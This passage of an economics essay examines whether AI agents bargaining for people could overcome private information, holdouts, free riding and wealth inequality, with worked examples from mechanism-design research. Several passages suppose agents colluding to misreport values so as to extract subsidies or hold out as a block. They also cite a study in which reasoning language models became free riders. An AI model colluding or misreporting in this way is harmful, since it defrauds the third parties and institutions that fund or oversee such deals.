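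The simplest exception is a deal that everyone knows to be worthwhile. If the shift can never earn more than 110 and quiet is always worth at least 120, a price of 115 suits both sides whatever their exact figures, and neither gains by misreporting. But the two may not use that price. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that when the gap between the two sides' ranges of possible values is small, bargaining can still fail if one side has much more bargaining power. Suppose quiet is worth between 120 and 320 to the neighbour, with every figure equally likely, and the owner, whose shift earns 100, can make a single final offer. He asks for 210 and risks losing a deal that he knows to be worthwhile. If the range were 300 to 500, he would ask for 300 and she would always accept. Coase's conclusion holds under private information only when the gap is wide enough to rule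 out such failures, whoever holds the right and whoever has the bargaining power.

This gives agents some room to help. An agent that has studied rents, working hours and thousands of earlier deals may narrow the range of possible figures for the other side. The subsidy in Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula shrinks as an overlap becomes less likely, but it reaches zero only when the overlap is gone.

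Efficient trade may also be possible when the two sides' valuations are correlated. On the day of a football match, a parking space near the stadium is worth more both to its owner and to a driver who wants it. Each side's report then carries information about the other's valuation, so a procedure can reward consistent reports and penalise inconsistent ones. But whoever runs the procedure has to know how the valuations are correlated, which is hard to establish for a dispute between two particular neighbours.

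Matters are worse when one side's private information also affects what the deal is worth to the other. Ausubel and colleagues discuss George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which only the seller knows the quality. Suppose the car's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the car is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Every sale would be worthwhile. But at a price of 0.8, only sellers who value their cars at less than 0.8 will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.6 to the buyer, and she refuses. The same happens at any other price, and no other bargaining procedure produces any trade either. Some side effects may resemble this case. A factory usually knows more than its neighbours about what is in its smoke, so a generous offer from its agent could give them reason to worry.

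Uncertainty about something other than values can be harmless. If the two sides know each other's reservation prices and are unsure only how much delay harms the other, they can trade at a price in between. The theorem also assumes that wealth does not affect how much people want the good. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that people want the good more as they get richer, and find that efficient trade is possible if what people want does not depend too strongly on their private information. Coase's argument makes the same assumption as the theorem, so in this case departing from his conditions can make efficient bargaining easier.

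Outside money always works in principle, but the full subsidy is expensive. In the uniform case, a council would have to pay 1/6 on average to raise the gain from 9/64 to 1/6, more than six times the improvement. The scheme in which the seller receives the buyer's reported value is also open to fraud. If the buyer's agent agrees beforehand to report 1 and the seller's agent to report 0, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 1, and they can share the money even if quiet is worth nothing to anyone. Easy communication between agents would make this simpler to arrange.

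A small subsidy can raise the guaranteed gains by more than the subsidy itself. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee of one half to markets with many buyers and sellers, and calculates how it changes when an outsider covers part of the deficit. A subsidy of 1 percent of the possible gains raises the worst case from 50 to at least 56.6 percent, and a 10 percent subsidy raises it to about 73.5 percent.

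### Large markets

Losses also shrink quickly as more traders compete. Suppose many owners want to sell identical parking spaces and many drivers want to buy one. In a procedure that Preston McAfee published in 1992, an organiser ranks the drivers from the highest value down and the owners from the lowest cost up, and pairs them off for as long as the value exceeds the cost. If necessary, the organiser then cancels the least valuable of these trades. The remaining drivers pay the cancelled driver's value, and the remaining owners receive the cancelled owner's cost. No remaining trader's report sets their own price, so honesty is best, and the buyers pay at least as much as the sellers receive. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the loss as "at most one near-indifferent trade". With 20 worthwhile trades, at least 19 go ahead, and they produce at least 95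 percent of the possible gain.

Ordinary markets do well even without this device. Ausubel and colleagues report that when equal numbers of buyers and sellers trade at a price that balances supply and demand, the lost gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their number, so doubling the traders cuts the loss to about a quarter. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a well-designed market with six traders on each side captures 99.31 percent of the gain. Finding eleven other traders therefore does more to help an agent overcome the problem of private information than exchanging a million messages with a single opponent. Agents should be good at searching, so this counts in favour of Shahidi and colleagues' optimism about shopping, hiring and housing.

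### Dividing the right before bargaining begins

Two neighbours cannot recruit more traders, but the law can change what each owns at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987, *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*) studied partners who each own a share of something that should end up with one of them, such as a family house after a divorce. If the partners' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a voluntary, efficient procedure without a subsidy is always possible when they own equal shares and never possible when one of them owns everything.

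Shares help because the partners do not know whether they will end up buying or selling. Suppose the law gives the owner some nights of the week and the neighbour the rest. If the neighbour exaggerates what quiet is worth to her, she may get more for her nights, but she may also have to buy his at an inflated price. Her temptations to overstate and understate partly cancel, so it takes less to keep her honest. With sole ownership they cannot cancel, because the seller always gains from a higher price and the buyer from a lower one.

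The shares need not be equal. For two people whose values are spread evenly over the same range, efficiency is possible as long as neither holds more than about 79 percent. If the nights are interchangeable, the owner could hold five of the seven but not six. Cramton and colleagues also describe a form of bidding that achieves the efficient result whenever one exists, in which the highest bidder gets everything and all the partners pay or receive sums that depend on all the bids. They suggest that towns that all need a hazardous-waste dump could use such a method to decide which town should take it and how much the others should pay that town.

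The remedy works only under certain conditions. Pommey, in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, notes that whoever values the thing most must have enough money to buy out the others. Loertscher and Marx show that when two people's ranges of possible valuations overlap, the two must also have equal bargaining power. How the law divides the right also matters. Yenmez (2012), in *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently*, shows that when there are several different goods and each person wants only one, efficiency is possible if everyone owns an equal share of every good, but impossible if each person owns a separate good. Krier's 11 p.m. curfew looks more like separate ownership, since the host owns the evening and the neighbour owns the night. If Yenmez's result carries over to noise, giving each a right to alternate Saturdays might help them bargain better.

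Where the right can't be shared, it still matters who gets it. Segal and Whinston show that with two people, the subsidy needed for efficient bargaining is smallest when the law gives the right to the person expected to value it more. They also examine liability rules, under which the owner may run the shift whenever he pays the neighbour a fixed sum in damages. No such rule makes bargaining fully efficient. But if the owner's profit and the neighbour's harm are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200, the best sum is the neighbour's average harm, 100. The owner then runs the shift whenever it earns more than 100. Even if the two never speak, this rule achieves 75 percent of the gain that perfect bargaining would bring over simply giving one of them the sole right.

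So a court that knows only the average harm can do nearly as well as the best voluntary procedure, which captures 84 percent. But the neighbour loses her right to refuse, and must accept 100 even for noise that does her 180 worth of harm. Letting the two bargain from this starting point improves the result further. Segal and Whinston found, however, that damages set close to zero, or close to the highest possible harm, lead to worse bargains than giving one side the whole right.

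When people have private information, the choice of legal right therefore affects both who pays and how often they reach a worthwhile deal. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, reaches a similar conclusion for goods that a whole group shares.

### Which disputes resemble markets

How much private information hinders agent bargaining depends largely on whether each side could make much the same deal with somebody else. Buyers and sellers can easily do this with off-peak electricity, parking spaces in a busy district, or holiday flats in the same resort. In these markets, agents could bring thousands of buyers and sellers together, and nobody would gain much by misreporting their private information.

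Bargaining between agents could work well for Krier's delivery truck in a grid of streets but badly on the only road to a warehouse. Krier assumes that the residents' agent announces a price that reflects the harm from the fumes. Suppose the harm is £1 and the agent knows only that a detour would cost the truck between nothing and £6, with every figure equally likely. The residents then earn the most, on average, by charging £3.50. At that price, a truck that could take a detour for £3 does so, which wastes the £2 that the bargain was supposed to save. But if five parallel streets would serve the truck equally well, an agent that charges £3.50 loses the business to one that charges less, and competition pushes the price down towards the £1 harm.

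Most quarrels between neighbours involve only two parties in this sense. The woman beside the factory can buy quiet only from its owner, who can sell it only to her. The same is true of the confectioner and the doctor in Coase's example, and of neighbours in dispute over a late party or an extension that would block a window. A city may have ten thousand such disputes, but each pair bargains alone, so having many disputes does not create competition. The disputes do produce data, which could help a court set sensible damages or help agents estimate what a quiet night is usually worth.

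A dispute also isn't a thick market just because it involves many people. The 10,000 residents near Krier's other factory all breathe the same air, so the factory cannot replace one resident's consent with another's. According to Segal and Whinston, the subsidy needed per trader falls towards zero as an ordinary market grows, but outsiders may eventually have to cover the whole cost of a good that everyone shares.

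## The objection from holdouts and large groups

When a deal needs many people's consent, any one of them can stop it. Suppose ten people own the plots that a developer needs, and nine have agreed to sell. The nine plots are useless without the tenth, so its owner can ask for nearly all the project's profit. Economists call an owner who does this a holdout. Every owner can see the advantage of signing last, so each has a reason to delay.

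*Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) describes how Colombia's government ran into this problem when it tried to combine land for housing and infrastructure. It needed the consent of hundreds of sellers, and many demanded a disproportionate share of the gains. Investors who need many patents for one product face the same difficulty. Lü's formal proof of the Coase theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that any two people who could both gain from a swap will make one.

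### Testing the bargaining club

Krier hopes to prevent holdouts with his bargaining club, whose common price is meant to leave owners no reason to exaggerate the minimum they would accept. To test this, suppose ten owners have minimums, in thousands of dollars, of 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 90, for a total of 630. The developer values the whole site at 1,000, so a deal would create gains of 370.

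Krier does not say how the software sets the common price, but the lowest price that satisfies everyone is the highest minimum any owner reported, 90. The developer then pays 900 and builds. But the owner who reported 90 set the price. If she had reported 99, the developer would still have bought the site, for 990, and she would have received 9 more. An owner gains nothing by exaggerating if her figure stays below the highest one, but even the owner who needs only 40 could report 99 and receive it.

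An owner who does not know the developer's limit has to be more careful, since a report above 100 prevents the deal. She may still exaggerate. If she thinks the site is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2,000 to the developer, and the other nine owners are honest, her best report is 145. The club then asks for 1,450 and the developer refuses.

The club can also fail when everyone is honest. If the last owner really needs 110, paying all ten the common price would cost 1,100 and the deal fails, even though their minimums add up to only 650 and a deal would produce gains of 350. Paying each owner their own minimum would save this deal, but it would give all ten a reason to exaggerate that minimum.

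Owners may also refuse to join, because the club is voluntary and the developer needs every plot. If the owner with the minimum of 90 stays out, the other nine settle for 80 each, or 720 in total, which leaves the developer up to 280 to pay her. The owner with the minimum of 40 could get up to 190 in the same way. Each of them would therefore prefer to stay out while the other nine form a club.

Economists do have a scheme that makes honesty the best strategy for everyone, called the VCG mechanism after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *VCG Auction Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* (2013) explains that when one buyer deals with several sellers, the payment to each seller depends only on what the others report. Here, each owner would receive the highest figure they could have named without stopping the deal. The other nine minimums add up to 540, so the last owner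 receives 460. The owner with the minimum of 40 receives 410. Every owner receives 370 more than their minimum, and together they receive 4,330.

To give the developer a reason to report his value truthfully too, the scheme charges him only the sum of the owners' minimums, 630. An outside party has to provide the remaining 3,700 to secure gains of 370. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) notes that VCG can need outside money even for a deal between two people, but with ten indispensable sellers the subsidy is ten times the gains. Kominers and Weyl warn that the scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If the ten owners' agents agreed to report minimums of zero, each owner would receive 1,000.

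### Why consent becomes less likely as groups grow

A deal that needs everyone in a large group to agree can fail even if nobody is greedy. Kominers and Weyl imagine a buyer who needs 100 plots and makes each owner an offer so generous that they are 95 percent likely to accept. The chance that all 100 accept is 0.95^100, which is less than 1 percent. Krier's factory has 10,000 neighbours. Even if each were 99.99 percent likely to accept its offer, there would be only a 37 percent chance that they all accepted.

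A cleverer procedure does not solve the holdout problem. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where only each person knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that under very mild conditions, if these values are independent, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer, and the probability of a yes still goes to zero.

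Suppose a developer can pay up to 80 per plot, and each owner's minimum price is equally likely to be 40 or 90. The average minimum is 65, so with many owners the deal is almost certainly worthwhile. But an owner whose minimum is 40 can claim that it is 90. In a group of two, that claim might well kill the deal, but in a group of a thousand it hardly affects the total, so the owner risks almost nothing by making it. Since an owner who needs 90 must receive at least 90, everyone else can get that much by lying. The developer would then have to pay about 90 for every plot, which is more than he can pay. If he could pay 90, he could offer that price to every owner and they would all accept.

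Kominers and Weyl (2011) argue in *Concordance among holdouts* that when nobody has much influence on the outcome, each person can demand the full gains. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds a similar result for procedures designed to be robust to uncertainty about how people's values are distributed. Under these procedures, the chance that a group provides a shared good goes to zero as the group grows, even when enough members value the good highly to make it worthwhile.

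Present-day AI agents have a more basic difficulty reaching agreement in large groups. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents built on language models could agree on a single number. The agents had no preference about which number they chose, so none had a reason to hold out. Across hundreds of simulations they still failed to agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. The failures were mostly from running out of time or stalling, and adding a few disruptive agents reduced agreement further. Better models may well overcome this failure of competence, but better reasoning would not remove the problem Mailath and Postlewaite identified, because their result already assumes that everyone reasons perfectly.

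### Free riding on a coalition

A coalition whose members have to pay is also vulnerable to free riding. Take again the factory whose extra emissions would cost each of 10,000 residents $200 a year. Suppose the law permits the emissions and they are worth $1.5 million a year to the factory. The residents could pay the factory that amount each year to drop the plan. If everyone contributed, each would pay $150 a year to avoid a $200 harm. But a resident who doesn't contribute would breathe the same clean air as long as the others paid the factory.

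*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that economists had overlooked people's choice of whether to take part in bargaining. If bargaining is really voluntary, people make this choice first, and only those who take part then negotiate with each other. Dixit and Olson found that the outcome can range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, even without transaction costs.

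In the factory case, the coalition may or may not form. It needs at least 7,500 members to raise $1.5 million. If nobody expects the others to join, nobody joins. If exactly 7,500 join, none of them wants to leave, because the deal would collapse, and none of the other 2,500 wants to join. The emissions stop, but the members gain nothing, since each pays $200 to avoid a $200 harm. If the price were slightly lower, the smallest coalition that could afford it would leave each member less than 3 cents better off, because if they gained more, one member could leave and the rest could still pay.

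So if joining costs even 3 cents, this coalition falls apart. Dixit and Olson likewise find that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome. Krier expects AI to cut legal bills to pennies, but a cost of a few cents would still prevent this deal.

In laboratory versions of the game, people fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than this theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. There was little evidence that talking beforehand helped. AI agents may be less generous than people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had language models play games in which each player chooses how much to put into a common pot and whether to join an institution that can punish or reward other players. It found that models trained to reason became free riders. These models are now old, but a better agent would not necessarily contribute more, because an agent that serves its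 principal well will keep her out of a coalition that will succeed without her.

The residents could rule out free riding with a contract under which nobody pays unless all 10,000 sign. But each of them could then hold out for a discount.

Free riding can occur even when contributors can deny the benefit to those who stay out. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Buying the good cable together would leave each family 8 better off. If one family instead refuses to contribute and bargains for access later, the two will split the value of that access equally. The other family then does best to buy the poor cable, which leaves it 5 better off, compared with 4 if it buys the good one. The family that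 waited gains 10 instead of 8, but the families' combined gain falls from 16 to 15.

Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem* later used a more general model of contracts and found that two parties reach an efficient outcome even if they are free not to negotiate. With more than two parties, every outcome the model predicts is inefficient in some situations, because some people gain by staying out of the contract. The paper notes that this free riding can be avoided if individuals do not own all their actions, which means giving up some of the rights that the bargaining started from.

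### Three-party bargains that never settle

Bargaining among three parties can fail even when everyone takes part and nobody has secrets. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with two factories, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. The firms' profits depend on which of them cooperate.

| Who cooperates | Their joint profit | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
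| Nobody | – | – | $35,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 | C: $24,000 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | B: $8,000 | $39,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | A: $3,000 | $39,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | – | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for the laundry to pay both factories to close. Suppose it does, and they divide the $40,000 so that A gets $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. Together, B and C have $35,250 but could make $36,000 without A, so they leave. A can respond by offering B a better deal, C can then make A an offer, and so on.

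No other division works either. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must get at least $15,000 together, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. These sums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms together need at least $41,000, but they have only $40,000. Economists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group would want to leave, and here the core is empty.

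*The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) points out that the problem disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. The laundry can then stop them without paying, and it would not sell them permission to continue, because the smoke costs it $16,000 and they could offer at most $15,000. So the law affects whether a stable bargain exists, contrary to the claim that the parties reach the same outcome whoever holds the right.

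Coase (1981), in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated that if pairs of firms kept making new deals and splitting the gains equally, A would average about $4,333 over time, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would be better off with the original three-way division, so they should be willing to sign a contract with penalties for leaving. He suggested that a factory that reopened pay the laundry $10,000, and that the laundry pay $20,000 to any factory it excluded.

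Such penalties bind the firms only after all three have signed. Before then, any two can still be tempted to sign without the third. But an empty core does not prove that bargaining will fail. As Ellingsen and Paltseva observe, it only leaves the theory without a prediction.

Friction can even make an agreement more stable. Suppose every agreement costs $2,000 to make, however many firms sign it. Guzzini and Palestrini's formulas then imply that a three-way division is stable if A gets $4,000, B $9,000 and C $25,000. This stability is expensive, because the three-way deal adds only $1,000 to what any pair can achieve. Guzzini and Palestrini suggest that reputation can provide it for less, since firms known for breaking agreements find their next deal more expensive. AI agents that can renegotiate in a second at no cost would find it easier to keep switching partners, so they may need reputation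 systems like those Krier proposes to keep them in a deal. If the cost of an agreement rises steeply with the number of parties rather than staying fixed, as Aivazian and Callen assumed in a later paper, instability becomes more likely.

### Where competition limits holdouts

A holdout has less power when the buyer can replace a single plot than when the buyer must replace the whole site. Kominers and Weyl compare two cases in which each owner is 80 percent likely to accept an offer. A railway that has to cross ten stretches of land, with a choice of ten plots in each, will almost certainly find a willing seller in every stretch. A shopping centre needs all ten plots on any one of ten sites. Each site has an 11 percent chance of complete agreement, so the chance that at least one site succeeds is 68 percent. With thirty sites of thirty plots each, that chance falls below 4 percent.

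Copyright licensing is closer to the railway case. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents negotiate licences between creators and the companies that train AI models on their work. Rights holders and AI companies had already made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. A company can usually train a model without any particular novel, so a novelist who refuses a deal has little bargaining power. But if novelists' agents colluded and licensed their works only as a block, the novelists could hold out together. Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion among the new market failures that agents could cause, and want institutions to supervise the bargaining.

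### What the remedies leave of the right to refuse

Grossman, Pincus and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems*, looked for the best procedure that never forces an owner to sell below their minimum. In their scheme, developers bid for the whole site, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the owners divide the money in shares fixed beforehand. The sale goes ahead only if every owner's share covers their minimum. Owners can't raise their own payments by exaggerating their minimums. If the second-highest bid for the ten plots is 950 and the shares are equal, each owner gets 95 and the sale succeeds. But if that bid is 850, each owner gets only 85, so the last owner refuses and the 370 of gains from the sale are lost.

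Grossman and colleagues prove that no voluntary, self-financing procedure in which honesty is always best can complete every worthwhile sale, and that their procedure comes closest. Public information about what each plot is worth would help set the shares. Even this procedure is partly compulsory, because every owner has to take part and name a price. Most other remedies go further and weaken the owners' veto.

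Eric Posner and Glen Weyl have proposed taxing all property at values declared by its owners. Every owner would post a price, pay an annual tax on it, and have to sell to anyone who offered that price. Krier borrows the tax to discourage absurd demands. It would deter someone from naming $10 million, but it would do much less to deter modest exaggeration. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, the last of the ten owners would pay an extra $90 a year for reporting $99,000 instead of $90,000, and would receive an extra $9,000 if the developer bought. Exaggerating is worth it if the chance of a sale that year is above 1 percent.

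She does best to name her true price only if the tax rate equals the chance that someone willing to pay it turns up that year. If that chance is 10 percent, she owes $9,000 a year to keep a plot she values at $90,000. If the rate is higher, she does better to name less than her true price and risk losing the plot for that amount. The government therefore needs to know a good deal about the market before it can set the tax. Grossman and colleagues make a similar criticism of another self-assessment scheme, in which the right rate depends on what the owners believe. Under Posner and Weyl's version, an owner can still choose her price, but she pays tax on it every year and must sell to any buyer who meets it.

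Majority rule removes the individual veto more openly and is very effective against holdouts. If each of 100 owners is 95 percent likely to accept, all 100 will almost never accept, but at least 90 will about 99 percent of the time. In the voting model of Eliaz, Ray and Razin, any requirement short of unanimity also keeps disagreement from becoming certain as the group grows.

A vote counts how many people object but ignores how strongly they object. If six of the ten owners can bind the rest, the developer needs to offer only 65 each, and four owners have to sell for less than their minimums. The project is still worthwhile. But if the last owner's minimum were 400, the ten plots would be worth 940 to their owners, and a developer who valued the site at 700 could still buy it for 650. That sale would destroy 240 of value.

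Majority rule also lets the developer offer less, since a unanimous sale would have cost him 90 per plot. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) finds that voters can do better under unanimity because they get a better offer. The proposer sometimes prefers unanimity too, because a moderate offer is then very likely to succeed.

In a compulsory purchase, the state takes the land and pays the owners what it judges fair. American governments use this power thousands of times a year, according to Grossman and colleagues, sometimes for private developers. Detroit used it in the 1980s to assemble a site that it resold cheaply to General Motors. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld its use for private development in New London, Connecticut, and the decision caused a public outcry. Owners usually value their property above its market price, and the state does not learn how much more from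 a forced sale.

Kominers and Weyl add that developers may know more than the authorities about what a site is worth to its owners, so they could propose projects where official compensation falls furthest short. Kominers and Weyl would instead let the owners veto a sale as a group but not individually, and divide the proceeds according to the expected value of each plot. Each owner would receive the best estimate of what their plot is worth to them that can be made from other people's information. This works only if the group has a reliable way to decide whether to sell, which brings back the problems of voting and VCG.

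The table applies several of these procedures to the ten owners, assuming that they report honestly and that the state would pay 60 per plot.

| Procedure | Each owner receives | Owners who lose | If the last owner needs 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining club | 90 | none | no deal |
| VCG with outside subsidy | 410 to 460 | none | deal, with a subsidy of 3,500 |
| Equal shares of a 950 bid | 95 | none | no deal |
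| Vote of six out of ten | 65 | four, by 55 in total | deal, and four lose 75 |
| Compulsory purchase | 60 | five, by 80 in total | deal, and five lose 100 |

### Imperfect deals and planning fights

Krier concedes that better coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage, and says that preventing this "digital paralysis" will take clever design. He mainly defends the idea by comparing it with planning today, where political fights either block projects entirely, which wastes the possible gains, or force them through at the neighbours' expense. A bargaining club that completed only half of the worthwhile deals would still be better than a process that completed none, and its members would be paid.

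The comparison is most favourable when the developer needs the owners' land anyway. Ten owners who fail to agree in a club are no worse off than before, and the developer can try another site. The comparison is less favourable in Krier's example of an ugly building, where the developer needs every nearby homeowner's consent. A planning authority can usually approve a building over one neighbour's objection. Giving each neighbour a veto would create holdouts where none existed, and people who would have accepted the building without payment would have a reason to ask for money.

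Krier also suggests reducing the voting weight of people who repeatedly name extreme prices, which makes sense only if the neighbours decide by vote. With 10,000 residents around the factory in his example, some kind of vote is hard to avoid. The residents' agents could still estimate the harm to each household and distribute compensation far more precisely than a council does now. But residents who would have refused the payment would have to accept both the money and the fumes.

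## The objection from unequal rights and wealth

Even if agents knew each other's reservation prices, nobody held out, and every worthwhile deal went ahead, people could still reject the results, because bargaining starts from whatever rights and wealth the parties already have. If one person owned everything in a town and wanted to keep it, even that distribution would be efficient, because nobody could offer the owner a worthwhile trade.

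The same problem arises in ordinary disputes. Suppose a poor household lives beside a factory whose noisy night work is worth 400 a week to its owner. The household would pay at most 150 a week for quiet, but if it already had a right to quiet, it would demand at least 600 to give it up. If the factory holds the right, it refuses the household's best offer of 150, and the noise continues. If the household holds the right, it refuses the factory's best offer of 400, and the nights stay quiet. Bargaining costs nothing in either case, and both outcomes are efficient because the side without the right cannot offer enough to change them.

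Adding up gains and losses doesn't settle the matter either, because whichever arrangement is already in place appears to be the better one. Starting from noise, a change to quiet would cost the factory 400 and give the household quiet it would pay 150 for, a net loss of 250. Starting from quiet, a change to noise would earn the factory 400 and deprive the household of quiet it values at 600, a net loss of 200.

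In the factory example that introduced Coase's argument, the neighbour valued quiet at 160 whether she was buying or selling it, so the law affected only who paid. Here the law also determines whether there is noise, as it would for any night work worth between 150 and 600.

### Why the household has two prices

One reason is wealth, since a household cannot pay more than it has but can ask for any amount. Suppose a household has 200 a week to spend after rent and bills, and that each doubling of this sum would benefit it equally, which is a common simplification in economics. Paying 150 for quiet would leave it with 50, halving its spending money twice. If 150 is the most it would pay, it would need its spending money to double twice, from 200 to 800, before it would give quiet up, so it would ask for at least 600. Wealth can therefore explain the whole gap between 150 and 600 without any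 mistake by the household.

The table applies the same assumption to two richer households. One needs quiet as much as the poor household does, while the other would give up only 5 percent of its spending money for it.

| Household | Money to spend | Would pay | Would accept | If the factory holds the right | If the household holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, strong need | 200 | 150 | 600 | noise | quiet |
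| Richer, equally strong need | 2,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | quiet | quiet |
| Rich, mild wish | 10,000 | 500 | 526 | quiet | quiet |

Wealth matters much less when the stakes are small. If the poor household would pay 5 a week to get rid of a noisy fan, it would accept about 5.13 to put up with it.

Yet people often demand much more to give up a trivial item than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44 and let the rest bid for them. Since the owners had no special liking for mugs, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay only $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens redeemable for cash under the same rules,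 and those trades matched the theory, so transaction costs cannot explain the result.

Wealth cannot explain it either. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues gave some students a mug and offered others a choice between a mug and cash. Both groups could go home with either one, so neither was richer, but the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. This endowment effect, as economists call it, also appeared when people bargained in pairs with unlimited time. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed on a price for a ticket with a fixed cash value, but only 7 traded a chocolate bar, when 17 or 18 would be expected to if owning the bar didn't change how much people valued it.

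The researchers did not expect the effect to apply to things that people hold only to resell. A factory's owner probably thinks of the night shift as income, while a household may think of quiet as part of its home. If so, the effect would raise the household's selling price but not the factory's, and a household that already had the right would be even more likely to keep it.

Economists disagree about how general the effect is. Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?*, reviewed more than 150 studies and found the results too unstable to show that ownership generally changes how much people value something. Some of the most striking figures come from hypothetical questions. In one survey that Zeiler cites, duck hunters wanted an average of $1,044 to give up a hunting right that others would pay only $247 for. Ericson and Fuster (2014), in *The Endowment Effect*, consider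 the leading explanation to be loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults, using lottery tickets and real money. They found a gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay in every group they examined, but it was no larger among people who were more averse to losses. So the gap is probably real for at least some goods, even if nobody has established its cause.

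The cause of the gap matters for the design of agents. If the gap is a mistake, an agent might serve its user better by ignoring it, but if it comes from poverty or real attachment, ignoring it would harm the user. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct such tendencies or represent them faithfully. An agent that "corrected" the poor household's selling price from 600 to 150 might sell the household's quiet for 300 and leave the household worse off than before.

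An agent could make this error without anyone intending it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that several small language models, when pricing consumer goods, named lower prices as sellers than as buyers, the opposite of the usual human pattern. In *Cash or Comfort?*, a 2025 study of how language models price a user's inconvenience, some models consistently accepted modest payments for a user's discomfort, while others required much more. Newer models may do better, but an agent must still determine which of its user's two prices applies.

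### A rich person's wish and a poor person's need

A bid in money is not a good measure of need, even when an agent reports its user's wishes perfectly. Suppose a rich household and a poor one each live beside a factory that has the right to work at night, and that night work is worth 400 to each factory. The rich household would pay 500 for quiet, though it only mildly wants it. The poor household badly needs quiet but would pay only 150, because it also has to buy food. Only the rich household gets quiet, because only its bid exceeds 400.

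Giving poor people the right to refuse a harm helps them, but they may still end up bearing it. Suppose a delivery firm needs each family's consent to drive past their home, and every family would accept the fumes in return for 2 percent more spending money. A family with 200 a week would ask for 4, while a family with 2,000 would ask for 40. The firm's agent would choose the poorer family's street, and so would other firms' agents, until the fumes there became bad enough to raise the price.

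Supporters of bargaining can answer that the poorer family would rather have the 4 a week than cleaner air, so banning the deal would make it worse off. This is a good defence of that particular deal. But the family accepts such a low price because it has so little money, and the deal does little to change that.

### When sellers know what buyers would pay

Better information can increase the total gains while giving the seller a larger share of them. In the earlier example, the factory owner's night shift earned 100, and his agent asked for 150 because it did not know what quiet was worth to his neighbour. Averaged over all her possible values, he gained 12.5 a week and she gained 6.25. If his agent learns exactly what quiet is worth to her and can still make a single final offer, it asks for nearly that amount whenever it is above 100. Every worthwhile deal then goes ahead, and the average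 total gain rises from 18.75 to 25, but the owner gets almost all of it.

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied a less extreme case at ZipRecruiter, a website that employers pay to help find staff. They quoted random monthly prices to new customers, then used machine learning to estimate, from details such as location and the benefits offered to employees, how each customer would respond to different prices. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99. The most profitable single price was $327, and personalised prices would raise expected profit by a further 19 percent.

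Customers would lose from this overall, although 63 percent would pay less than $327. The total surplus of all customers, the difference between what the service was worth to them and what they paid, would fall by 25 percent. Some customers would face very high prices, up to $6,292. These customers' losses would exceed the other customers' gains and the company's extra profit combined, so the total gains to customers and the company would fall too.

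These figures are estimates from a model, but a second experiment supported its revenue predictions. ZipRecruiter limited personalised prices to $499 and earned $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 at a flat price of $249. Dubé and Misra estimate that with this limit, customers as a group would lose only 2 percent compared with the $327 price, while profit would rise by 8 percent. Personalised prices also tended to favour smaller companies, so someone who gives extra weight to the customers who benefit least might prefer personalised prices even without the limit.

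Personalised taxi fares can raise total gains while leaving riders as a group worse off. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises research by Nicholas Buchholz, Laura Doval and colleagues on 1.9 million ride requests in Prague. When they simulated a platform's switch from uniform to personalised fares, the number of trips increased and total gains rose by about 5 percent. The platform's profit rose by about 8 percent and the drivers' profit by more than 13 percent. Riders as a group lost 2 to 3 percent, although 62.5 percent of them gained.

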